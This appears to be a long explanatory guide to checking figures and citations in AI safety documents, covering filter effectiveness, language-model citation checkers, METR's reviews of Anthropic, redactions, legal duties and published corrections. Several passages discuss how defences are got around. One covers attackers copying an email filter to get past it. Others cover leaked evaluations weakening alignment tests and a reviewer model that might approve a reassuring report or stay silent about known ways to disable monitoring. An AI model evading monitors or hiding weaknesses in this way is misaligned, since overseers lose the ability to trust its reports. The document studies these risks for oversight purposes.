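Developers' own pages may contain figures. OpenAI's safety page for GPT-6 Astra, for example, supports the claim that OpenAI's monitoring flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as it flagged Sol in one simulation. The page doesn't support the claim that a particular safeguard halved the misbehaviour, because the two models may differ in many ways. OpenAI would have to test Astra with and without the safeguard to show that.

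### Checking an effectiveness figure

To check a claim about a safeguard's effect, the checker needs the baseline, meaning the result without the safeguard. Suppose that in a developer's test, 40% of jailbreak attempts succeeded without a filter and 10% succeeded with it. The developer could write that the filter "reduces successful jailbreaks by 75%" or that the system "blocks 90% of jailbreaks". The second claim sounds better, but the model refused 60% of the attempts without the filter.

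The figure also applies only to the tested model. If the developer's next model refuses 85% of attempts on its own, the filter can prevent at most 15 successes in every 100 attempts, half as many as before.

The filter also helps less against an attacker who keeps trying. By the formula for repeated attempts, someone who makes ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 99% of the time without the filter and 65% of the time with it, so the 75% reduction shrinks to about a third. Real attackers can also study a defence first. In one of MITRE's case studies, researchers built a copy of Proofpoint's email filter, learned from the copy what the real filter would accept, and got malicious emails past it. A test with a fixed list of old attacks wouldn't measure how well a defence withstands attacks designed to get around it.

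Side effects are easy to leave out. Suppose the filter also blocks 1% of harmless requests, and one request in 1,000 is a jailbreak attempt. In 100,000 requests, it would block 999 harmless ones and at most 100 attempts, so at least 90% of the blocked requests would be harmless. Safeguards, like tests, can also miss the same things, so two filters that each stop 75% of attacks may still stop only 75% together.

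The checker should record when the test was run, which may be long before publication, and search for later tests of the same defence. Later, stronger tests have overturned some reported defence rates, so an accurate citation can be out of date.

### The Longterm Wiki audit

Longterm Wiki's *Reducing Hallucinations in AI-Generated Wiki Content* (2026) is a mitigation page on an AI safety wiki, about ways to stop language models from making things up. The wiki's operators had a language model compare claims across the wiki with their cited sources. It checked 3,490 citations:

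| Verdict | Citations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1,990 | 57.0% |
| Minor issues | 918 | 26.3% |
| Inaccurate | 284 | 8.1% |
| Unsupported | 234 | 6.7% |
| Not verifiable | 64 | 1.8% |

The "83% accurate" figure on the wiki's dashboard includes citations with minor issues. Without them, the figure is 57%. About 15% of the citations are inaccurate or unsupported, compared with 7% to 10% with serious errors in most of the human audits. The wiki may well have more errors than a typical journal, but some of the difference could come from the model's mistakes.

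Records of individual checks on the hallucinations page are dated 3 April 2026 and list Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, as the checker. Some rechecks on that page reversed earlier verdicts because the model had not received the claim it was meant to check. Anyone who cites the 83% should therefore give a date and say that a language model did the checking.

Footnote 5 on the page is a good example of a stretched figure. The wiki gave hallucination rates of 2% to 18% for chatbots using retrieval with reliable sources, and 19% to 40% for conventional approaches. The figures come from *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots* (Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao, 2025), a study that put 62 questions about cancer, in Japanese, to six chatbots. Two used the website of Japan's National Cancer Center, two used Google search results, and two used no sources. Each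 pair had one chatbot based on GPT-4 and one based on GPT-3.5.

The hallucination rate was 2% with the cancer centre's website, 18% with Google and 39% without sources. The wiki's "reliable" range therefore includes the Google chatbots, which the researchers had built as a contrast to the reliable source. The 19% is also wrong as a rate for chatbots without sources, because it appears in the paper only as the rate for GPT-4 with Google on questions that the website didn't cover and as the rate for all six chatbots together.

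Haiku 4.5 graded the claim "partial", with 90% confidence. According to Longterm Wiki's record, the model flagged the mismatch over the 19% and the presentation of one study's results as a general range. It didn't mention that the 18% came from Google searches.

The study's figures also need the check for side effects, because chatbots with retrieval often declined to answer. Nishisako and colleagues divided the number of hallucinations by the number of questions, so a chatbot could lower its rate by declining. Dividing by the number of answers gives higher rates for the chatbots with retrieval:

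| Source used by the chatbots | Questions | Answers | Hallucinations | Rate per question | Rate per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer centre's website | 124 | 52 | 2 | 2% | 4% |
| Google search | 124 | 80 | 22 | 18% | 28% |
| None | 124 | 124 | 48 | 39% | 39% |

On the questions that the website didn't cover, the Google chatbots hallucinated in 17 of 38 answers (45%), and the chatbots without sources did so in 21 of 62 (34%). These samples are small, but there is no sign in them that searching Google made the answers more reliable. Declining to answer may be the best response when a patient asks about something with no good evidence, but a page that quotes the fall in hallucinations should still mention the fall in answers.

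Two other details limit what the study can support. According to the abstract, two clinicians independently reviewed the answers, but the methods section describes one reviewer who consulted a colleague about unclear cases. The researchers also ran the chatbots in 2024, so the rates may be very different for current models.

Other footnotes on the page have similar problems. In footnote 3, the wiki gave GPT-4 a hallucination rate of about 3%. Longterm Wiki's checker couldn't find this figure in the source, which reported only that GPT-4 was "40 percent more likely to produce factual responses than its predecessor". In footnote 25, the wiki stated that training on human feedback reduced GPT-4's factual errors by 40%. The checker's note first states that the source doesn't mention this reduction, then that it does.

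If both 40% figures come from the same result, its meaning has changed twice. A comparison with an older model is now presented as the effect of one training method, and a rise in correct answers is presented as a fall in errors. The percentages for that rise and fall can differ. If a model went from 60 correct answers in 100 to 84, its correct answers would rise by 40% but its errors would fall by 60%.

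In footnote 58, Longterm Wiki presented one company's experience as general advice. A data scientist at the company, Tredence, had written that retrieving 20 chunks of text was "the magic number for the Query Bot", a single product. The wiki presented 20 as the "optimal balance". The wiki's checker flagged this, but gave equal prominence to the wiki crediting the company instead of the employee.

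All four footnotes got the verdict "partial". If the dashboard counts "partial" as a minor issue, all four add to the 83%, including footnote 3, which covers a hallucination rate for GPT-4 that the checker couldn't find in the source. Footnote 3 also covers a claim that chatbots in general hallucinate 3% to 27% of the time when summarising documents, and the source does contain that range. If each claim had its own row, the GPT-4 rate would be marked unsupported.

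## Using language models as checkers

Language models make it practical to check every citation in a long document, including those a human checker would leave out of a sample. Longterm Wiki's operators gave 3,490 citations to a small language model. At ten minutes per citation, one person would need about 580 hours to check them all. But some of a model's verdicts will be wrong, so its users need to know roughly how many, and which citations a person still has to read.

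### How an automated checker works

RefVerifier, a prototype for peer reviewers, is a good example because Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026), in *RefVerifier*, tested its stages separately. It works like this:

1. Software finds the sentences that contain citations. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then works out which words belong to which citation. If a sentence cites one paper for a filter's accuracy and another for its speed, the tool compares each paper only with its own half of the sentence.
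2. The tool looks up each reference in three databases and flags contradictions that could mean someone invented it.
3. It searches free archives for the full text and checks that the file matches the reference.
4. The model reads the whole cited paper, picks out the relevant passages, and gives one of four verdicts with an explanation.
5. The user clicks on a verdict to see the passage highlighted in the cited paper.

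The tool took 11 minutes to check a typical manuscript, mostly to fetch the references. Printing the relevant source passage with each verdict is especially useful, because a person can often confirm or reject the verdict quickly by reading it. Models can misquote, so a tool should search the source for the passage's exact words before printing it.

RefVerifier's verdicts need converting to the five-grade scale before they go in a claim register. "Not Supported" means the source conflicts with the claim, so it becomes "contradicted". "Not Enough Information" means the tool couldn't reach a confident verdict from the cited document, so a person has to find out whether the claim is unsupported or part of the source was missing.

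Other tools process less text. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes a system that uses a model to judge whether the abstract of the cited work supports the claim. CiteVerify, which Sadeghi and Khajavi describe in *Lab Notes*, also starts with the abstract but fetches the full text if the abstract isn't enough. The tool in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) gives the whole cited paper to Gemini 2.5 Pro but checks at most ten statements per document, whether the document is a long journal article or a 240-page system card.

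That tool also includes an instruction for the model to use only the attached paper. This is sensible because a model might otherwise approve a well-known claim from memory even when the cited paper doesn't contain it.

### Where the stages fail

The tool RefVerifier found the full text of only 57.6% of 992 references, with 86% found in computer science and 35% in biomedicine. Of the 421 it couldn't get, 231 had no free copy, but 113 had one that the tool missed. A check of the downloaded files confirmed that 93% were the right paper. Some users also found that the tool returned "Not Supported" when a paywall limited it to a paper's first pages, instead of reporting that it couldn't read the rest.

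The missing sources would be different for safety documents. System cards are free to read, but the tool in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* downloads sources only from arXiv, so it would miss a card published only on the developer's website. No tool can download a developer's unpublished test report. A tool should label claims that depend on such a report "cannot be checked" and, in its summary, count them separately from the claims it passed.

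Even when the tool has the source, it may pick the wrong passage. In 98% of cases on abstracts, RefVerifier's top three passages included one that human annotators had marked. On full papers, the rate was 68%. The full papers came from *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* (Sarol, Ming and colleagues, 2024). The search software used in that study missed almost half of the marked sentences, even when it returned 20 sentences per citation. Some of these misses are harmless, because several sentences can support the same claim and annotators often choose different ones. But the choice of passage affects the verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with the human verdict on 73 of 100 citations when given the annotators' passages, and on 64 when given three passages chosen by the software.

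Even the right passage can mislead without its context. CiteVerify opens the full text only if the abstract seems insufficient, so a claim that matches the abstract passes even if the paper later limits the finding. Abstracts can omit such limits, as the title of the 1980 letter on addiction did. Claims also need context, so RefVerifier flags sentences with unclear pronouns and has the model rewrite them, but users complained that the extracted claims sometimes included unrelated sentences from earlier in the paragraph.

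Many tools miss evidence in tables and figures because they only search running text. Sarol and colleagues left out citations whose evidence was in a table, figure or supplement, although they describe such citations as fairly common. Their results therefore don't show how well a tool would handle the many system card results that appear only in charts. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) uses a vision model to describe each figure in words, which should help, but a person should still read the value from the chart if a critical claim depends on it.

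Finally, the model may approve a claim because it sounds like something the source would contain. This leniency was the main weakness of early checkers.

### Tests against human judgement

Sarol and colleagues had five life sciences students annotate 3,063 citations to 100 highly cited biomedical papers. The students found problems with 39% of the citations, although in about a third of these it was unclear what the author was citing. In February 2024, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the citing sentences, each with five sentences retrieved from the cited paper. The models had to label each citation as accurate, not accurate or irrelevant.

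The models' F1 scores combine the share of a model's flags that are right with the share of the errors it finds, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored 0.80 on accurate citations, 0.48 on irrelevant ones and 0.09 on inaccurate ones. If all its "not accurate" labels were right, a score of 0.09 would mean that it found only about 5% of the inaccurate citations. GPT-4 got 65% of the labels right overall. It could have done almost as well by approving every citation, since about 64% of the whole collection counted as accurate.

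Both models are now long out of date. When Mocan and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra on citations from the same collection, using the annotators' passages, it had a different weakness. It often answered "Partially Supported" for citations the annotators had accepted. Its verdicts matched the human ones 72% of the time if that answer counted as approval, but only 32% of the time if it counted as "Not Enough Information". The difference means the model gave that answer to an accepted citation in at least 40 of every 100 cases, so anyone who treated "Partially Supported" as a flag would get many false alarms.

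Some of those verdicts may be right under the strict rule for safety documents, which requires support for every component of a claim. The human labels are also uncertain, since the annotators' kappa for the verdicts was 0.18 in the first phase and 0.31 in the second before they discussed their disagreements. This may be why more computing effort didn't help GPT-5.6 Terra, which scored 72%, 73% and 72% at low, medium and high effort.

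Mocan and colleagues also ran the whole tool on eight real manuscripts, where it agreed with one annotator on 71% of 145 citations. In most of the disagreements, the annotator marked a claim as supported and the tool marked it as partially supported (25 of 118 claims). If those 118 are all the claims the annotator accepted, a program that always answered "Supported" would have agreed with the annotator 81% of the time while finding no errors, so a single accuracy figure is a poor way to choose a checker. The manuscripts contained too few bad citations to show how many the tool would catch.

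Developers also use automated checkers to grade other AI systems. SourceCheckup, for example, tests whether the sources chatbots cite support their medical statements. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that, in SourceCheckup's tests, the cited sources did not fully support some answers, even when the links worked and the model could retrieve documents.

Sadeghi and Khajavi used CiteVerify to compare two versions of a system that writes physics reports. The share of supported claims in one nuclear physics report rose from 49.5% with the first version to 81.6% with the second. They do not report any comparison with human judgement, so a reader can't tell how much of this rise came from better citations and how much from the checker's mistakes. The number of contradictions rose from 65 to 86, which they attribute to stricter evaluation of a larger set of claims. The larger set is enough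 to explain the increase, because contradictions made up 2.0% of the 3,293 claim–citation pairs from the first version and 1.9% of the 4,611 from the second.

The wording of the question can also change the verdict. Tirupathi and colleagues asked the model GPT-OSS-120B about 120 invented cases in which a risk did not apply. It wrongly concluded that the risk applied in 32 cases when the claim was "this is a risk", and in 55 when it was "this is not a risk". Their own tool's results also changed with the wording, although they describe it as insensitive to it. With the negative version, its false alarms fell from 33 to 11, but the real risks it missed rose from 4 to 23 out of 200. One easy precaution is to give the model both the claim and its opposite, and have a person check any case where the two answers conflict.

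### False alarms and missed errors

Suppose a document has 1,000 citations and 150 of them are bad, which is close to the share that Longterm Wiki's checker reported. An automated checker catches 80% of the bad citations and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad citations | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Good citations | 85 | 765 | 850 |
| Total | 205 | 795 | 1,000 |

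Only 120 of the 205 flags, or 59%, are right. The 795 citations that pass still include 30 errors, or 3.8%.

The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how many bad citations there are to find. If *p* is the share of citations that are bad, *s* the share of bad ones that the tool catches and *f* the share of good ones that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

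The same tool would give these results on three documents with 1,000 citations each:

| Bad citations | Flags | Share of flags that are right | Errors among the citations that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 205 | 59% | 30 of 795 (3.8%) |
| 8% | 156 | 41% | 16 of 844 (1.9%) |
| 2% | 114 | 14% | 4 of 886 (0.5%) |

In a carefully prepared document, six out of seven flags could be false alarms, and people checking them may start to skim after repeatedly finding nothing wrong. A flag is therefore only a reason to check the source. Anyone who published all 205 flags in the first example as errors would be wrong about 85 of them.

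In that example, people would have to read the sources for the 205 flagged citations, which is about a fifth of the work of checking everything. They should also read the source for every critical claim, even if the tool didn't flag it. If three critical claims have bad citations and the tool has an independent 80% chance of catching each one, it will miss at least one 49% of the time.

People should also check a random sample of the citations that passed. A sample of 60 from the 795 has about a 91% chance of including at least one of the 30 errors, and the number of errors found in it gives a rough estimate of how many the tool missed. The missed errors will probably be subtler, such as a claim that repeats the source's wording but drops a condition. GPT-4, for instance, did much better at spotting irrelevant sources than at spotting inaccurate descriptions of relevant ones.

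These figures apply only if the tool can open every source. If it could open only 57.6% of them, as in RefVerifier's test, and errors were equally common among the rest, it would catch about 69 of the 150 bad citations, or 46%. Someone would have to find the other sources by hand or mark them as unchecked in the register.

A second automated checker with the same error rates could help. If the two checkers made their mistakes independently and a flag from either counted, together they would catch 144 of the 150 bad citations. Flags would rise to about 306, including 162 false alarms. But the two models may well miss the same subtle overclaims, and then the second checker would add false alarms while catching few extra errors.

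### Claude's review of the August 2026 Risk Report

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic asked an instance of Claude Mythos 5 whether the draft of its August 2026 Risk Report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The model had access to internal Slack channels, internal documents and the company's codebase, and the review took 24 minutes.

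An ordinary citation checker compares a claim with one source, but Claude could look for relevant facts that the draft left out. Outsiders can rarely check for such omissions, as the missing survey answer in the February report showed.

Claude called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms, which Anthropic published:

- One section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
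- A mechanism for excluding data, on which the section relied, had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about alignment. Claude argued that the company could have published a less specific account.

Anthropic's claim that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely rests partly on its alignment assessment. The leaked evaluations matter here because a model that saw test material during training may pass the test whether or not it is aligned, which makes a clean result weaker evidence. thezvi worries more generally that Anthropic knows what it will measure and is likely to manage its models accordingly, and notes that Claude's review raises the same concern.

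Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time. It published the report anyway. Claude also disclosed that Anthropic's senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the risk level.

Claude began its review by stating its conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models." The conflict is more direct than that, because the reviewer, Mythos 5, is one of the two models that the misalignment argument covers. If it were misaligned, it might have a reason to approve a reassuring report. A reader would already have to trust the model to rely on its approval, so that approval is weak evidence that the models are safe.

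The criticisms deserve more weight because they count against the developer's case and Anthropic's staff could compare them with the company's records. Outside readers can't see those records, so they would have to grade the details as "cannot be checked". Anthropic's agreement that the criticisms were fair is still some evidence for them.

A checker model reveals much less when it doesn't mention a problem than when it reports one. According to thezvi, Anthropic knew of some simple ways to disable its monitoring, but Mythos 5 and Model 2 did not mention them when asked to guess the monitoring's most important weaknesses. A model that didn't know about a weakness and a model that hoped to exploit it could give the same answer.

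A well-aligned model could also miss problems. Anthropic trained Claude, wrote its question and decided what it could read, so Claude may share some of the company's assumptions about risk. Claude's question was also narrower than METR's in October. A report can describe the company's evidence faithfully even if that evidence is too weak to rule out misalignment, so Claude's approval doesn't conflict with METR's criticism.

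Anthropic could make such a review easier to trust by publishing a list of the kinds of records the model opened and having a person confirm each finding. It could also give another developer's model the same access, which would remove the most obvious conflict of interest but would expose Anthropic's internal messages to a competitor's system.

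## Outside review, legal duties and published corrections

When Claude reviewed the August report, it could read Anthropic's internal records, but it was judging its own developer. People who check safety documents face a similar trade-off between access and independence. Independent reviewers usually see only the published text, because seeing most of the evidence usually requires working for the developer or getting its permission.

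### What each reviewer can see

| Reviewer | What they can see | Why they might overlook a problem |
|---|---|---|
| The document's authors | All the evidence, including abandoned tests and earlier drafts | They already believe the conclusion, and a correction could delay a release |
| Internal reviewers | Most of the evidence, if they ask for it | They share the authors' employer and many of their assumptions |
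| Invited outside reviewers | Whatever the developer shows them | They have little time and may want to be invited back |
| Other readers | The published text and its public sources | They can't tell what the authors left out |

People with access can still miss a problem. Anthropic uses classifiers to block answers that could help someone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that these classifiers did not run on 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic's staff missed the gap for eleven months, and outside readers had no way to find it. Anthropic disclosed it in the August 2026 report and, according to rud.is, retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

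Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team critiques AI safety documents. For Opus 4.6, the staff who tested the model for dangerous capabilities wrote a report, and the team critiqued it before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made their decision. The team also reviewed a draft of the 2025 pilot risk report. Anthropic gave METR that review, the unredacted report, and sample data from its alignment tests.

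METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows how an outside reviewer can help correct a report before publication. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it expected its assessment to depend on, and asked Anthropic to confirm them. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. An early version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 and 3, and some of those were new, so at least 11 of the original issues were no longer listed. Readers of the published report can't see most of the mistakes this process removed, and METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist.

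### What METR saw and what Anthropic redacted

For the pilot report, Anthropic asked METR to judge its redactions on four points, which would suit any redacted safety document:

- what kind of information the developer removed, and how much
- whether the developer's public reasons for removing it are convincing
- whether the redactions balance the developer's interests against the public's
- whether any redacted passage affects a point on which the reviewer disagrees.

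METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified on balance. It asked Anthropic to summarise some hidden evidence about how much more capable Claude Opus 4 was than an earlier model, and Anthropic added a description of what it had shared. Readers still couldn't check that evidence, but they could tell what kind it was.

Later engagements had different terms. For the February 2026 report, Anthropic shared an internal review, the survey's questions, and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its feedback. That is reassuring about this review, although even an unused veto can influence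 reviewers, if they leave out criticism they expect the company to block.

METR also studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in early 2026. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could approve which unpublished evidence METR disclosed, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states at the top that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to the conclusions. Every review that draws on secret evidence should include a statement like this, because otherwise readers can't tell a trivial redaction from a critical one.

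On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". A Ukrainian article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives more of the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its veto but can still require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architectures. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

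Three weeks later, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The redaction statement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lets Anthropic redact any non-public information, which covers much more than the categories announced in October. The work began two months before that announcement, so the newer terms may not have applied to it.

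Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can examine one part of the case, which uses a combined index of benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny gives these results:

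| Analysis of the index | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

These figures give stronger support to the claim that progress has sped up than to the claim that it has doubled. Any further conclusion depends on METR's reading of the hidden evidence, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second group with the same access might therefore have reached a different conclusion, and a checker would have to grade that part of the case "cannot be checked".

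Redaction can also make a claim sound more certain. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which was the threshold for concern. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

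The public sentence overstates what the private one supports, because it turns a close call into a plain "not yet". Only someone with both versions could have found this in August. Anthropic said it made its November redactions because details could help competitors. That reason makes sense for training methods but is hard to apply to a few words of doubt about Anthropic's own estimate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

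In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but suggests that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the rest. Congress could then read the evidence without the company's permission and still keep the sensitive parts secret.

### Whether METR is independent

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, for four main reasons.

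The first is personal ties. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that these relationships would probably disqualify METR under the rules for auditors of company accounts, and suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest.

METR's funding is another concern. METR doesn't take payment from developers but does accept free use of their models. Gyges also traces $10 million of its recent funding to a RAND Corporation programme. That programme got its money from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic and whose former chief executive now works there and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects the grant-maker meant the money to reach METR, but admits this can't be proved.

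METR is also small, with about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The November study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work.

Finally, Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't send away its supervisors, who work for the government. Everyone involved knows that an evaluator who is too critical could lose access.

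METR's later reviews partly address this. In October it judged Anthropic's report too weak to rule out misalignment, and in November it disagreed with the company about the research threshold. An organisation that only wanted to please Anthropic probably wouldn't have published either judgement. But METR accepted in both reviews that the overall risk was low, so nobody has yet seen what would happen if it concluded that Anthropic should withdraw a model. The redactions in November also support Gyges's point about authority.

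The tokens seem less troubling than the ties. METR used the tokens from the November study mostly to analyse Anthropic's data, so they were more like a resource for the work than a fee. They would matter more if METR came to need them for its other research. Anthropic's own criteria are that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is the hardest of these to meet for a team that works on Anthropic's laptops.

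METR's independence matters much more when readers can't check its reasoning. Its reasoning for criticizing the 16-person survey is public, so anyone can check it regardless of who its staff are friends with. When a verdict is based on redacted evidence, readers have to trust METR. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but more evaluators will help only if some of them check the same claims separately.

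Anthropic doesn't always use the outside checks available to it. According to thezvi, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not. Aswad (2026) also asks, in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, whether Anthropic's approach will lead to meaningful oversight.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans developers of the most powerful models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not mislead people about whether they follow their published safety framework. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and the maximum penalty is $1 million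 per violation, which is small for companies of this size.

The word "materially" limits the ban to statements that matter. The law also exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A table labelled with the wrong model's name would probably be exempt. But a developer that leaves an error in place after being told about it will find it harder to argue good faith, so a checker should report errors in writing and keep a dated copy.

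SB 53 lets developers redact required documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could therefore compare the redacted and full versions later, as METR did with Anthropic's August report.

The EU's AI Act sets legal duties, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet them. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose a systemic risk. They must justify their view that the risk is acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which amounts to listing the main defeaters. They must also update the report if they have reason to think something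 has seriously undermined the justification. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

The AI Office gets far more detail than the public, who may see only a summary. The European Commission can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests for information.

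Neither law requires a developer to cite a source for every claim or publish a list of corrections. A system card could comply with both and still contain many citations that a checker would mark as unsupported.

In September 2026, several developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge is voluntary, not a legal duty.

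Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with detailed rules. Cotra warns that talk of auditing AI companies puts "the cart before the horse", because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. An auditor could still do much of what a citation checker does, such as confirming that a test took place, that the developer reported its result correctly and that a safeguard was switched on. That last check might have caught the classifier gap sooner.

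### How developers correct their documents

Anthropic puts a changelog on the second page of its system cards. Its entries vary in how much they let a reader check.

In the log for the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic records that it removed a quotation that came from Claude Opus 4.6, and names the section it was in. The log doesn't include the quotation, so a reader who has only the new version can't tell which words were attributed to the wrong model. Anthropic also records that it corrected the findings from Eleos AI Research in two sections to match the group's latest report. It doesn't describe the old findings or how they changed, so someone who had cited them would have to find the first version and compare it with the new one.

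The Opus 4.6 card's entry about Anthropic's earlier commitment is better. It gives the old wording, the new wording with "frontier" restored, and the reason, but it doesn't explain what difference the word makes. The commitment was to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. A week later, in the card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic described Sonnet 4.6 as "not a frontier model" and published only a short sabotage risk assessment. Under the uncorrected wording, a reader could have argued that Sonnet 4.6 needed a full report if it was more capable than Opus 4.5.

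The log for the Sonnet 4.6 card has enough detail for a reader to check the arithmetic. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so marking nine more answers as wrong should lower the score by 0.71 percentage points, which matches the reported fall from 74.72% to 74.01%. Anthropic adds that it re-verified only the best-scoring single-agent setup, so the card's scores for other setups may still include answers that the model reached by unintended means.

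A second correction in that log contains a numerical discrepancy. When several agents worked on the questions together, the new screening flagged 11 answers, five of which were still correct after a re-run. Losing the other six should have lowered the score from 82.62% to 82.15%, but the new figure is 82.07%, which implies a loss of seven. One more answer may have changed for another reason. The difference is trivial, but readers can find it only because Anthropic published the counts.

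OpenAI handled its launch post for GPT-6 Astra differently. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, used copies saved by a web archive to trace how the figures changed on 3 and 4 September 2026:

| Figure | First version | Later on 3 September | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
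| Hardest FrontierMath problems, Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Hardest FrontierMath problems, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| Hardest FrontierMath problems, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (hacking), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

Small changes can make a large difference to a comparison. Sol hallucinated 2.9 times as often as Astra in the first version and 4.7 times as often in the second. Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 in mathematics went from about 10 points to 20 and then to 15. The post would have fully supported anyone who cited its figures that evening, but those figures were gone by the next day.

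OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the tools and the test run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of "available model performance". That could explain some of the changes, but the fall of almost 10 points for Fable 5.1 is larger than that. The hallucination rates also returned to exactly their first values, which looks more like a switch between two sets of results than random variation. For ExploitBench, OpenAI said the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy.

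The changes did not all favour Astra. On a health benchmark, for example, OpenAI raised the scores of two Anthropic models by 1.5 and 1.9 points. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are not unusual, because developers are still adjusting the model and test setup in the last days before a launch. Chen would like companies to report what changed in the assessment whenever they revise a score.

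Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card contained "barely any details" about the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. With 100 questions, a rate of 4.2% would have a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so chance could explain the difference between 4.2% and 2%. With 10,000 questions, the margin would be about 0.4 points, and the difference would need another explanation.

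### What to record in a correction

A good correction gives the old text, the new text, the reason for the change and its effect on the conclusion, along with the date and the place in the document. The examples above meet this standard to different degrees:

| Correction | Old text | New text | Reason | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview: quotation removed | No | Not needed | Yes | No |
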